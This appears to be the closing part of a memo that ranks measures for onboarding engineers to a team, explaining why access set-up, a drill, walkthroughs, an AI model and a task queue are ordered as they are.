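| 6 | AI assistant | 40 | 1.7 |
| 7 | Task queue | 90 | 3.8 |

Set-up and access come first because an engineer without permissions can't use anything else on the list, and because approvals can take weeks, which extra effort during a crisis won't shorten. The drill comes second, although the evidence for it is weak, because it is the only item that can show that the others don't work. The team can also run it before building the other items, to see where newcomers get stuck.

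Walkthroughs take little effort, particularly if the team records explanations its experts are giving anyway. The map ranks just behind them because the trials of context files were disappointing. But the team's own agents will use the written reasons every day, so the team will recover part of the effort even if no newcomers arrive.

The exercise could easily rank higher, because it is the only item that directly teaches people to judge results, the skill transferred engineers lack most. But it also takes the most hours to build, and a change of method can make it useless, so it suits a team that expects to hire in the next few months. The assistant is sixth because what it adds to an ordinary coding agent is mostly access to the documents it searches, so it can only be as good as they are.

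A full task queue is the part least worth building far in advance, because its entries go out of date. If the team writes two or three good entries and a template now, experts will have examples to follow and the drill will have something to test. The team can write the remaining entries once it knows the release date and which questions the release depends on.

A team that can spare only one week of an expert's time should write the access checklist, run a single drill, and fix whatever held the engineer up the longest.
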